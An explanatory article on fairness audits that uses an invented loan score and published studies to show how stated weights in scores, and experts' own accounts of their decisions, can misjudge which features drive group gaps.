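# Expert Judgement of Feature Impact in Fairness Audits

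## What is a fairness audit, and who decides which features it examines?

A fairness audit examines whether a decision system treats groups or individuals unequally or produces unequal results for them. The system may be a points table that a bank clerk fills in or a statistical model that ranks thousands of job applicants. The practice grew out of field experiments that social scientists ran to uncover discrimination, including one in the United States in the early 1970s. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) gives a common definition of the modern version: "a process of investigating the functionality and impact of decision-making algorithms". An auditor can study how the system works (its functionality) or what results it produces (its impact).

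Few auditors have the time or the data to check every feature of a system against every group, so they usually start from a list of features to examine. That list often reflects an expert's view of what drives the outcome.

### A loan score as an example

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income, years at their current address, postcode and age. Each of these is a feature, meaning a recorded attribute of a person or case that a decision system can use. The lender puts every feature on a scale from 0 to 100. Postcode takes only the two extreme values, 100 for areas the lender favours and 0 for the rest. The score is a weighted average:

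score = 0.4 × income + 0.3 × years at address + 0.2 × postcode + 0.1 × age

Applicants above a cut-off get the loan. An auditor wants to know whether women do worse than men.

Sex is a protected attribute, a feature on which unequal treatment is legally or ethically suspect. The formula does not include sex, but it could still treat men and women unequally, because an ordinary feature can carry information about a protected attribute. Such a feature is called a proxy. If women in this population have moved house more recently than men, years at address is a proxy for sex.

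A group gap is a difference between groups in average score, approval rate or error rate. Suppose men average 60 on the scale for years at address and women 40, men average 55 on income and women 50, and both average the same on postcode and age. If years at address has a weight of 0.3 and income a weight of 0.4, the gap in average score is 0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

Auditors can also examine two features together as a feature pair, which is either two protected attributes or one protected attribute and one ordinary feature. For example, suppose the lender has equal numbers of younger and older men and women among its applicants, and approves 60% of younger men, 70% of older men, 55% of younger women and 45% of older women. An audit by age alone would find no difference, since younger and older applicants both have an approval rate of 57.5%. An audit by sex alone would find approval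 rates of 65% for men and 50% for women, but would miss that the rate for older women is 10 percentage points lower than for younger women.

The interaction is the part of two features' joint effect that the sum of their separate effects does not account for. Starting from younger men at 60%, being older adds 10 points and being a woman subtracts 5, so addition predicts 65% for older women. The true figure is 45%, so the interaction is minus 20 points. The formula has no rule about older women, but this pattern can arise merely because older women in this population moved most recently.

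### Five meanings of "this feature drives the outcome"

An expert who says that income drives the loan decision could mean several things. The claim could be about income's stated weight, which is the number the designer gave it. It could be about income's association with the real outcome, which is how closely income went together with repayment in past data, regardless of how the score uses it. It could be about the model's reliance on income, which is how far the score moves as income varies among actual applicants. It could be a stronger, causal claim that changing income alone would change repayment. Or it could be about income's contribution to a group gap, which in a weighted average equals income's weight times the difference between the groups' average incomes.

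The table's figures for the loan score are invented but consistent with each other. A "typical step" is one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely applicants differ.

| Feature | Stated weight | Correlation with repayment | Change in score per typical step | Causal change in repayment rate per typical step | Contribution to the gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40% | 0.25 | 6 points | 4 percentage points | 2 points |
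| Years at address | 30% | 0.10 | 7.5 points | 1 percentage point | 6 points |
| Postcode | 20% | 0.05 | 10 points | none | none |
| Age | 10% | 0.30 | 2 points | none | none |

Income has the largest stated weight and the largest causal effect. Yet the score varies most with postcode, because applicants cluster at the two ends of that scale and so differ more on it than on any other feature. Age predicts repayment best without affecting it, because this lender found many of its older customers through an employers' scheme that brought in people with secure jobs. Years at address leads only on the measure the auditor cares about, producing three quarters of the gap. Postcode contributes nothing to a gap by sex but might contribute a great deal to a gap by ethnicity.

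Researchers who build audit tools make similar distinctions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses an example with income, age and gender to introduce a measure of how strongly a difference between groups shows up along each feature. The paper warns against reading this measure as ordinary predictive importance or as a causal effect.

A feature's effect on a decision also depends on how close the applicant is to the cut-off. Losing eight points makes no difference to a woman who scores far above it, but denies the loan to a woman who would otherwise have just cleared it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports this problem in software that screens job applicants. Ranking decisions by the size of a feature's influence can put them in the wrong order, because much of that influence never moves anyone across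 the cut-off. A claim about feature impact therefore means little unless the person making it specifies the outcome and the measure.

### Where judgement enters

The law lists protected attributes, but auditors rarely test all of them. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, sex, age and other characteristics, so the loan score above uses a protected attribute as an input. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders check for discrimination. One engineer said that firms mostly test for race and sex and are "not very interested" in working out tests for the rest, because regulators accept what they already do. Some laws require audits to cover only a few attributes. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), New York City's Local Law 144 requires an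 audit of hiring tools by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity, and leaves anything further optional.

Academic auditors have similar habits. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024), a review of audits of online platforms, found 46 studies that looked at group attributes. Of these, 38 examined gender, 17 age, 17 race and only 3 religion. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) reviewed 73 fairness studies in healthcare in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*. Of those studies, 67% compared the sexes, 64% racial or ethnic groups, and 7% income groups. The three researchers object that comparing such groups assumes auditors already know who is at risk.

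The search for proxies depends even more on judgement. Lenders in the interviews by Black and colleagues typically begin with a "qualitative variable review", in which staff ask whether each feature is intuitively related to creditworthiness. They then check whether any feature correlates highly with a protected characteristic. A former regulator had seen firms keep green, yellow and red lists, with red features barred from models and yellow ones set aside for more analysis. A feature such as years at address could easily be placed on the green list.

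From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used a simple score to pick out students who might be falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The score was higher for vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) sorted the 2014 students into clusters using only those three features. In the cluster flagged most often, the score marked 50% of students as high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background. In the cluster flagged least often, the figures were 3% and 10%.

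Pairs of features mattered too. Young students in general were less likely to have a non-European background, but students aged 15 to 18 who lived within a kilometre of their parents were much more likely to. The score covered more than 350,000 students, and its bias went unnoticed for over ten years. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

After finding a gap, an auditor still has to judge how much of it is legitimate. In the loan example, an auditor who accepts income as a fair basis for lending subtracts 2 points and reports a gap of 6. An auditor who also accepts years at address, because it slightly helps predict repayment, reports no gap. EU law allows a neutral rule with unequal effects if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and US lenders look for a business justification. Black and colleagues describe one institution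 that compared a model's predictions with each group's historical default rate and rated the model low-risk if it did not worsen the disparity.

The US rules on this point are changing, so an auditor with the same data and the same model may have to answer a different legal question next year. The doctrine of disparate impact, which forbids unjustified practices that produce unequal results whatever their intent, used to shape much of this testing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed it from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, although courts have consistently read the Act itself as containing it. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing such claims. According to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*,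 two organisations sued over the changes to Regulation B in October 2026.

The last choice is which combinations of groups to examine. Madaio, Stark and colleagues warn in *AI Fairness Checklist* that looking at each group separately may obscure harms to people who belong to several. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly, and according to *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, a guide to measuring performance group by group, tests meant to give conclusive evidence are most feasible for a small number of groups. Such tests also need clear hypotheses, which somebody has to supply.

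### How teams choose what to check

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), the first systematic study of these choices in industry, drew on interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten companies and a survey of 267 more. Several teams met to imagine everything that could go wrong, then tested for the problems they had thought of. Their members doubted that this was enough, since nobody on a team knew every kind of bias. One technical director said that people start with ethnicity and gender when they should choose the groups to suit the problem; for software that marks essays, the relevant groups may be native and non-native speakers.

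Many teams learned of problems from customers or the press. One engineer said, "You'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% agreed strongly that their teams had often found serious issues only after release, despite user studies. Among respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected that some existed. The researchers had recruited partly from teams that had received bad publicity, so the interviewees may have been more motivated than most, which makes indifference less likely to explain their difficulties.

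In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) studied how practitioners choose which groups to examine. The study involved 33 practitioners and included workshops where teams from three technology companies worked on planning a fairness evaluation. Participants wanted to consult domain experts and the people affected, but they had no process for doing so and relied on their own experience. They ranked groups by how severe the harm seemed, how easily they could get data or fix the problem, how bad the publicity would be, and what customers wanted. One team considered speakers of British English because the fix would be quick, though the researchers thought this group was unlikely to have especially poor service.

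More recent interviews show more documentation, but about the same dependence on individuals. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners with varied backgrounds across 23 countries. Some kept formal records of fairness requirements. Others took instructions from a supervisor or a client, and one team met with the finance department to decide which features to exclude. Many had no set technique beyond looking over the data, and one participant thought a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%.

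Lending is the best case, because the law has required this work for decades. Every regulated institution that Black and colleagues heard about had a fair lending team and a required procedure, but the procedures varied widely. At one firm, staff often skipped statistical testing for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because they were not sure what they would change. Most participants said their firms reduced disparities mainly by removing one feature at a time and retraining the model, which does not test combinations of features. The sample included no one from smaller institutions, and legal caution may have affected the answers.

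AI experts usually choose the protected features, the fairness metric and the threshold for an acceptable gap, according to *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), but the lay people in that study considered a much wider range of features.

### Why auditors rely on experts

Fairness audits need human judgement partly because law and context are not in the data. A file of loan applications doesn't show that age is legally protected, or why women have moved house more often. Holstege and colleagues built a tool that finds suspicious clusters automatically, but they say it cannot establish prohibited discrimination without human experts to weigh the result against the law. Local knowledge matters as well. A developer told Holstein and colleagues about an image-captioning system that misidentified celebrities from some countries. Nobody on the team knew what those celebrities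 looked like, so they couldn't pick out the right photographs to correct it.

Protected attributes are also often missing from the records. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally have no self-reported data on race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Black and colleagues found no comparable method for most other characteristics. Sex is often missing too, so the auditor of the loan score might be unable to compute the 8-point gap. In Europe, data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health. The Dutch auditors had only aggregate figures on students' origins, from the national statistics office. Without records of an attribute, auditors cannot directly calculate its correlation with a feature, and may have only an informed guess about proxies to start from.

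Time is another constraint. A product manager told Madaio and colleagues that the company was shipping to every region at once and that anything slowing this down caused tension. Participants in Boufaied and colleagues' study often put deadlines and missing functions ahead of fairness. In the 2019 survey, only 21% said their team gave fairness a high priority, and many of the interviewees did the work on their own initiative. One of them told Holstein and colleagues that the team's user testing was "more of a spot check" and wished for a "full bias scan".

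## Do the weights in a score tell its designers how much each feature counts?

The designer of a score chooses every weight in it but can still misjudge how much each feature affects the results. In the loan score, postcode has half the weight of income but makes more difference to applicants' scores. This is because applicants' features vary by different amounts and often rise and fall together, and the formula doesn't show either fact.

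### Measuring effective importance

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, proposed a way to check stated weights against data. They studied composite indices, which are mostly weighted averages, like the loan score, and which rank countries on development or universities on quality. They measure the importance of a feature as

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

where y is the score and xᵢ is the feature. To calculate it, sort the applicants by their value on the feature and take the average score at each value, which is E[y | xᵢ]. The variance of these averages shows how much the score tends to change with the feature. Dividing it by the variance of all the scores gives a fraction between 0 and 1, the feature's effective importance. If it is 0.5, the variance of scores among applicants who share the same value is, on average, half the variance among all applicants. When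 the average score rises in a straight line with the feature, effective importance is simply the squared correlation between the two.

If the four features of the loan score are uncorrelated, each one's effective importance is the square of its typical step divided by the sum of the four squares. The typical steps are 6 points for income, 7.5 for years at address, 10 for postcode and 2 for age, so postcode has an effective importance of 51%, years at address 29%, income 18% and age 2%. The designer's stated weights were 20%, 30%, 40% and 10%.

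A designer can correct for unequal spread by standardising the features, which means rescaling each to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. According to Paruolo and colleagues, most designers instead put every feature on a common range such as 0 to 100, which gives the features the same endpoints but can leave their spreads unequal. Standardising works poorly when a few people have extreme values, makes scores hard to compare from year to year, and leaves the correlations between features unchanged.

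### Equal weights with unequal importance

Paruolo and colleagues use the example of a university dean to show the effect of correlation. The dean wants to judge staff equally on publications, teaching and administrative work, so he standardises all three and gives each a weight of 1/3. Publications are uncorrelated with the other two, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7.

The variance of the score is (3 + 2 × 0.7)/9, or about 0.489. The covariance of publications with the score is 1/3, so their effective importance is (1/3)²/0.489 = 0.227. Teaching has a covariance of (1 + 0.7)/3 with the score, because people who teach well also tend to score well on administration. Teaching and administration therefore each have an effective importance of 0.657. Someone who publishes a lot could fairly complain that the dean's "equal" score gives teaching nearly three times the importance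 of publications.

The three figures add up to 1.54 because teaching and administration share much of their variation, and the measure counts the shared part for both. An older measure from psychological testing divides the variance of the score into parts that always add up to 1. It also puts publications last, but with a smaller imbalance. Publications get 0.227 and the other two get 0.386 each, a ratio of 1.7 instead of 2.9. Paruolo and colleagues prefer their own measure partly because the older one can give negative shares.

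Unequal spread can do as much damage as correlation. In another version of the example, the three features are uncorrelated but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. The effective importance of publications is then 7/9, and that of teaching and administration 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for these two, which must be a slip, since the figures for uncorrelated features add up to 1.)

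### Six published indices

Paruolo and colleagues then measured effective importance in six real indices. They fitted a smooth curve to the plot of each index against each of its features and compared the variance of the curve with that of the index. They divided each feature's weight and importance by those of the feature with the largest weight, and defined the mismatch as the largest difference between the two ratios for any feature. In the 2009 Human Development Index, for example, school enrolment has a third of the weight of GDP per capita but 96% of its importance, a mismatch of 0.63.

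| Index | Stated weights | Effective importance | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2010 | One third each for health, education and income | 0.84, 0.87, 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | One fifth each for five areas | 0.76 for rule of law, 0.50 to 0.63 for the rest | 0.34 |
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | 10% or 20% for each of six features | 0.65 to 0.88 | 0.36 |
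| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | 40% academics' opinion, 20% staff–student ratio, 10% employers' opinion, 30% other features | 0.81, 0.21, 0.54 for the three named | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | 33% life expectancy, 22% literacy, 11% enrolment, 33% GDP per capita | 0.80, 0.78, 0.81, 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Two sevenths each for resource use and "sustainable world", one seventh for each of three others | 0.64 and 0.06 for the first two, 0.04 to 0.21 for the others | 0.91 |

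The 2009 Human Development Index shows how little weights can matter. Its four features have correlations of 0.70 to 0.81 with each other, so countries rank in much the same order on each one. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, a component with two sevenths of the weight had almost no association with the final score, because countries that did well in one area tended to do badly in another. The designers discussed the problem with the researchers, and the 2010 version was considerably better balanced.

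In the Times Higher Education ranking, the opinions of academics and employers together counted for more than the designers had stated. Paruolo and colleagues saw this as indirect support for critics who had accused the ranking of linguistic bias.

The mismatch figures need careful reading because effective importance depends on the square of a weight. If two features are uncorrelated and equally spread, the one with half the weight has a quarter of the importance. The staff–student ratio had half the weight of academics' opinion and 26% of its importance, which is about what this rule predicts, although the paper treats it as a shortfall. But the rule doesn't explain the large mismatches. It predicts that enrolment in the 2009 Human Development Index should have a ninth of the importance of GDP per capita. The actual figure was 96%, so the mismatch is even larger than the weights alone suggest.

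### When no set of weights works

A designer who learns of a mismatch might try to choose new weights that produce the intended importance. Paruolo and colleagues call this the inverse problem, and for straight-line relationships they found an exact solution:

w = Σ⁻¹g / (1′Σ⁻¹g)

Here Σ is the table of the features' variances and covariances, and g lists each feature's intended importance relative to the first, converted to the right scale. The denominator makes the weights add up to 1. To make the three features equally important, the dean needs weights of about 0.46 for publications and 0.27 each for teaching and administration.

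This solution is unique, so if it includes a negative weight, no set of positive weights can achieve what the designer wants. Paruolo and colleagues calculated it for five of their six indices, leaving out the 2010 Human Development Index because it was already well balanced. Four of the five needed negative weights. A university or country would then lose points for doing well on something the designers regard as good, which would be hard to defend to those being ranked. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with all positive weights, which were 0.16 for one of the two most important components and 0.41 for the other.

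Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, extended the method to curved relationships and found the same obstacle. The Resource Governance Index rates how openly countries manage oil, gas and mining. Its designers gave reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and three other components 0.2 each. When the four importance figures were rescaled to add up to 1, reporting practices had an importance of 0.303, only slightly above the 0.276 for safeguards and quality controls. To reach the intended figures, the designers would have to raise the weight of reporting practices to 1.30 and lower that of safeguards to −0.46. When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting practices, and its importance still reached only 0.372. South Africa fell 31 places in the ranking of 58 countries under these weights.

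Weak correlations make the problem much easier. In an index of how well European landscapes retain water, Becker and colleagues found positive weights that made all five features equally important.

They also split each feature's importance into a part that comes from the feature itself and a part that comes from its correlation with the others. To isolate the first part, they remove whatever the other features can predict about the feature and measure the importance of what remains. In the Resource Governance Index, the correlated part was larger for all four components. This matters to the lenders who try to reduce disparities by removing one feature at a time, because removing a feature whose importance comes mostly from correlation may hardly change the score. The remaining features carry much of the same information.

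Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, recommend building the correction into the score from the start. In their simulation, two of five features had twice the weight of the others and should therefore have had four times the importance. The uncorrected score had this ratio when all the correlations between features were similar, but not when they varied widely. The corrected score kept it throughout. Their correction uses the same algebra as the solution to the inverse problem, so it can also produce negative weights, which they do not discuss.

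### Why the least important feature can produce the whole gap

Effective importance describes score differences among everyone scored, but a fairness auditor wants to explain the gap between groups. That gap depends on each feature's weight and on how much the groups' averages for that feature differ.

Suppose the dean's staff fall into two equally large groups that differ only on publications, by one standard deviation, perhaps because one group has taken more parental leave. Their average scores then differ by 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The standard deviation of the score is the square root of 0.489, or 0.70, so the gap is about 0.48 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve within each group and the dean promotes the top fifth of all staff, about 27% of one group and 13% of the other will be promoted. Publications produce the whole gap, but an auditor who examined the three features in order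 of effective importance would look at publications last, because their effective importance is by far the lowest.

If the dean corrected the weights to match the stated intention of giving all three features equal importance, inequality would increase. The gap would grow from 0.48 to 0.68 standard deviations, and the promotion rates would become roughly 30% and 10%.

Correlation can also produce a gap that the designer did not foresee. Suppose teaching and administration correlate because both reflect time spent on campus, and one group, such as parents of young children, is one standard deviation lower on each. The gap in the score is now 2/3, or 0.95 standard deviations. For this group, teaching and administration amount to one consideration with two thirds of the weight, although the dean thinks of the score as three separate considerations.

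Weights may matter little when features mostly agree. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) offers some support for this. It compared ways of combining five indicators for ten invented countries, and 13 of 16 alternatives gave rankings close to those from a simple average. But the changes mostly affected countries with unbalanced profiles, and a group that matches everyone else on most features but falls behind on one has that kind of profile.

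*Revealing algorithmic rankers* (Stoyanovich and Goodman, 2016), a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, discusses a real ranking of computer science departments in which one feature mattered more than its weight suggested. The formula gave a weight of 0.2 to the number of faculty, 0.3 to publications, and 0.5 to students' scores on the GRE, a graduate admissions test. The number of faculty had the lowest weight, but it decided which departments came top.

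*A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2018) presents software that shows such differences. It lists the designer's weights, called the "Recipe", beside the features most strongly associated with a high rank, called the "Ingredients". In the paper's ranking of departments, GRE scores were in the recipe but did not correlate with the result. The typical score was about the same in the top ten as among all departments. Every department in the top ten was large. The software also tests whether the ranking is fair to a chosen group, in this case small departments, and shows the result alongside the recipe and ingredients.

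### Searching for fairer weights

If designers choose weights loosely, they may be willing to accept slightly different ones that treat groups more equally. Asudeh (2019), in *Responsible Scoring Mechanisms Through Function Sampling*, observes that people who write scoring formulas rarely aim for precision and instead settle for something that seems "reasonable". In one of the paper's examples, an estate agency promotes its three best agents based on sales and customer satisfaction. With equal weights, all three promotions go to the Chicago office. With weights of 0.9 on sales and 1.1 on satisfaction, which the owner might find just as acceptable, two of the three go to Detroit. (The paper shifts the weights the other way, but its arithmetic is wrong there and all three promotions would stay in Chicago.)

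*Designing Fair Ranking Schemes* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that looks for such alternatives. It treats each set of weights as a direction in space. As the direction turns, the ranking changes only where two candidates swap places, so a limited number of rankings covers every possible set of weights. The program works out in advance which weights produce rankings that pass a fairness test. When a designer proposes weights that fail, it suggests nearby ones that pass. In the paper's example, an admissions officer weights school grades and SAT scores equally and expects at least 200 women among the top 500 applicants, but finds 150. Women scored about 25 points lower than men on the SAT in 2014. The program suggests weights of 0.55 for grades and 0.45 for the SAT.

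The researchers tested the program on data about 6,889 people from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. A ranking passed if African Americans, about half of the people in the data, made up no more than 60% of the top 30%. Of 100 random sets of weights, 48 produced rankings that failed. The program found an alternative within an angle of 0.6 radians for all 48, and within 0.4 radians for 38 of them.

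These distances can mean large changes in the weights. With two features, the change in the admissions example is an angle of only 0.1. An angle of 0.4 would turn equal weights into 71% and 29%, and 0.6 would turn them into 84% and 16%. A designer with a firm view of what matters might well refuse such changes. In another test, the score favoured younger people and the fairness rule limited their share of the top 100. Only weights that gave age less than about a quarter of the total satisfied the rule.

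The program helps designers set weights and can apply limits by sex, race and age at the same time, but somebody must first tell it which groups to protect and what counts as fair. Some designers also choose unfair weights knowing what effect they will have. Asudeh and colleagues recall that colleges once gave a high weight to applicants' family ties with the institution in order to admit fewer Jewish students.

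Another approach is to ask how much difference it made that a designer chose one weight over the alternatives. Standke, Gatterbauer and Kimelfeld (2026), in *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, answer this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. In their example, four candidates have scores on two features:

| Candidate | Feature A | Feature B | Total with equal weights | Total with A doubled | Total with B doubled |
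|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 26 | 46 | 66 | 72 |
| 2 | 30 | 13 | 43 | 73 | 56 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 78 |

Doubling either weight reverses the order of three pairs of candidates, so the two choices are equally important to the ranking as a whole. But doubling B's weight moves candidate 4 from last place to first, while doubling A's changes nothing for that candidate. By the Shapley calculation, the choice of a low weight for B lowered candidate 4 by an average of 9/8 of a place, and the choice for A raised the candidate by 3/8. If candidate 4 were the only member of a minority, an auditor who measured importance over the whole ranking would miss which weight mattered to that person. For many kinds of ranking, exact calculation becomes impractically slow as the number of features and candidates grows, but random sampling gives good estimates.

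### Weights as exchange rates

A designer can reply that the weights are meant to set how much of one feature makes up for a lack of another, not to describe the population. In the dean's score, someone who is one standard deviation below average on publications makes up for it by being one standard deviation above average on teaching. This holds however the features are correlated, and a dean who intended exactly this has made no mistake.

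Paruolo and colleagues agree that the weights in an average are exchange rates between features, but they object that designers and readers treat them as measures of importance. One common way to set weights is to have experts divide 100 points among the features according to importance, which does little to encourage them to think about exchange rates. Kovacic's *Step 5*, a set of European Commission training slides on weighting, lists both "relative importance" and "trade-off" as things a weight can stand for.

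Exchange rates give designers a simple way to test their own judgement without calculating a variance. In the loan score, living in a favoured area adds 100 × 0.2 = 20 points, as much as an extra 50 points on the income scale. A lender who said that income counts twice as much as postcode might be surprised to have agreed to that trade. If so, the weight is wrong by the lender's own standards.

To work out how much a feature contributes to the gap between groups, an auditor needs both the exchange rate and the difference between the groups' averages on that feature. A designer can learn that difference only from data on the applicants.

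## Do experts know which features drive their own decisions?

Unlike the designer of a score, a loan officer who decides case by case has no weights to look up, so an auditor who wants to know what drove the decisions usually starts by asking the officer. The lender may later use the officer's answer to set the weights in a score. Both uses of the answer depend on self-insight, which is how closely a person's account of what drove their decisions matches the weights inferred from those decisions.

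### How researchers infer weights from decisions

Psychologists measure self-insight with a method that grew out of the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed to explain perception. As Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, people often have to judge something they cannot observe, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, from features they can observe, such as income. The features act as a lens between the person and what they are judging. Each feature has some correlation with the real outcome and some correlation with the person's judgement. Self-insight concerns only the correlations with judgement, so a loan officer could describe their own habits perfectly and still be wrong about who repays.

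In 1955, the psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied the model to ten clinicians who estimated the IQ of 78 patients from Rorschach inkblot tests (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*). He fitted an equation with four features to each clinician's estimates for half of the patients, then used it to predict the same clinician's estimates for the other half. The median correlation between the predictions and the estimates was 0.85. A weighted sum could therefore imitate a clinician quite closely, although this doesn't prove that clinicians add up weighted features in their heads.

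Later researchers often had no real outcome to compare with and studied only the person's side, an approach they call policy capturing or judgement analysis. To use it on a loan officer, an auditor would write about a hundred applications that vary in income, years at address, postcode and age, and ask the officer to rate each one. The auditor then looks for the weights that best reproduce the ratings:

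rating = b₀ + b₁ × income + b₂ × years at address + b₃ × postcode + b₄ × age + error

Linear regression finds the weights that minimise the squared errors. If the auditor standardises the features first, the weights are comparable. The auditor then asks the officer how much each feature counted and compares the answers with the fitted weights. The figures below are invented, and each column adds up to 100%.

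| Feature | Officer's stated weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 50% | 55% |
| Years at address | 10% | 30% |
| Postcode | 20% | 10% |
| Age | 20% | 5% |

The officer reported only a third of the fitted weight for years at address, which is a proxy for sex, even though the stated and fitted weights have a correlation of 0.72, which looks like fairly good self-insight. Among this lender's applicants, men are 0.8 standard deviations above women on years at address and 0.33 above them on income, and level with them on the other two features. An auditor who trusted the stated weights would attribute about a third of the gap between men's and women's ratings to years at address, but under the fitted weights, its share is 57%.

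Fitted weights apply only to the question the person was answering. Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018), in *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, gave 28 Irish GPs 34 versions of the same patient with back pain, varying five features. The GPs rated how serious each case was now and how likely the patient was to become disabled. For present severity, half of the GPs gave the most weight to current pain, and none gave the most weight to the patient's motivation. For future disability, 11 of the 28 gave the most weight to motivation. A GP who told an auditor that "pain matters most" could be right about one judgement and wrong about the other.

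### Doctors who named more features than they used

In 1971 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies that compared stated with fitted weights, mostly among clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. They concluded that people overstate the weight they give minor features and understate the weight they give the few major ones. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, quote their conclusion that all the studies found "serious discrepancies between subjective and objective relative weights".

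In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) presented 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol to 35 British family doctors in and around Plymouth. Each case listed 13 features, and the doctor marked how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug, from 0% to 100%. The researchers kept the correlations between features low so that regression could separate their effects. Afterwards they asked each doctor in which direction each feature had influenced their decisions and how much it had counted, from 0 to 10. The table shows eight of the features.

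| Feature | Doctors who said it influenced them (of 34) | Doctors with a statistically significant fitted weight (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
| Hypertension | 32 | 8 |
| Diabetes | 31 | 22 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 |
| Age | 26 | 10 |
| Sex | 25 | 5 |
| Occupation | 10 | 3 |

On average, doctors reported using about ten of the 13 features, but only about four had statistically significant weights in the regressions. The second figure is probably too low. With 130 cases and 13 features, a true weight of about 0.1 will often miss significance, so some doctors may have been right that they used a feature slightly. The average weights don't depend on that threshold, however, and they also differ from the doctors' reports. Doctors gave diabetes and family history the same median rating, 7 out of 10, yet the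 average fitted weight was 0.15 for diabetes and 0.06 for family history.

Evans and colleagues found that doctors were usually right when they denied using a feature, but less reliable when they claimed to use one. If this holds for other professionals, an auditor who asks experts which features they use will get a list that is too long, which wastes some effort, but that seldom omits a feature with a large weight.

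The interviews also revealed reasons that a regression could not show. Nineteen doctors said they were less likely to prescribe for smokers. Some thought the drug was a waste of money while the patient smoked, and others withheld it to press the patient to quit. Doctors also commonly asked why they should help people who would not help themselves. These reasons all produce the same negative weight on smoking, but an auditor deciding whether the treatment of smokers is legitimate would want to know which reason a doctor had.

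Doctors may claim so many features because they remember looking at them. Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring doctors' self-insight into their treatment decisions*, recorded which pieces of information 30 GPs chose to look at before deciding. The doctors' stated weights resembled the pattern of information they had looked at, but not the pattern of information that had changed their decisions. For example, a doctor who checks every patient's family history will remember checking it, even if it rarely changes the prescription.

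An earlier thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995), found evidence that doctors' accounts also partly follow an ideal of how they ought to decide. The doctors' stated policies agreed with each other more than the policies fitted to their decisions did. Agreement among experts can therefore mislead an auditor who interviews several of them and takes it as confirmation, because they may have learned the same textbook and still decide differently.

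Fitted weights can differ widely even within one specialty. Hancock, Mason and Murphy (2012), in *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations*, asked eight hospital doctors to diagnose heart failure in the same set of written cases. The chest X-ray accounted for 43% of the total importance among the two junior doctors, 26% among the three consultants and 6% among the three doctors ranked between them. The sample is too small to support conclusions about seniority, but it shows that an auditor who interviews one expert may learn little about how another decides.

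### Reasons that sound right

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements. In their view, people who are asked for a reason think of what would plausibly cause such a judgement and report that.

In their best-known demonstration, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but no one mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked whether position had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

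Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran an experiment that is closer to what a recruiter does. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee during the interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. The correlation between their accounts and the details' real effects was 0.94 for intelligence, but −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she would be and 0.11 for how flexible she would be.

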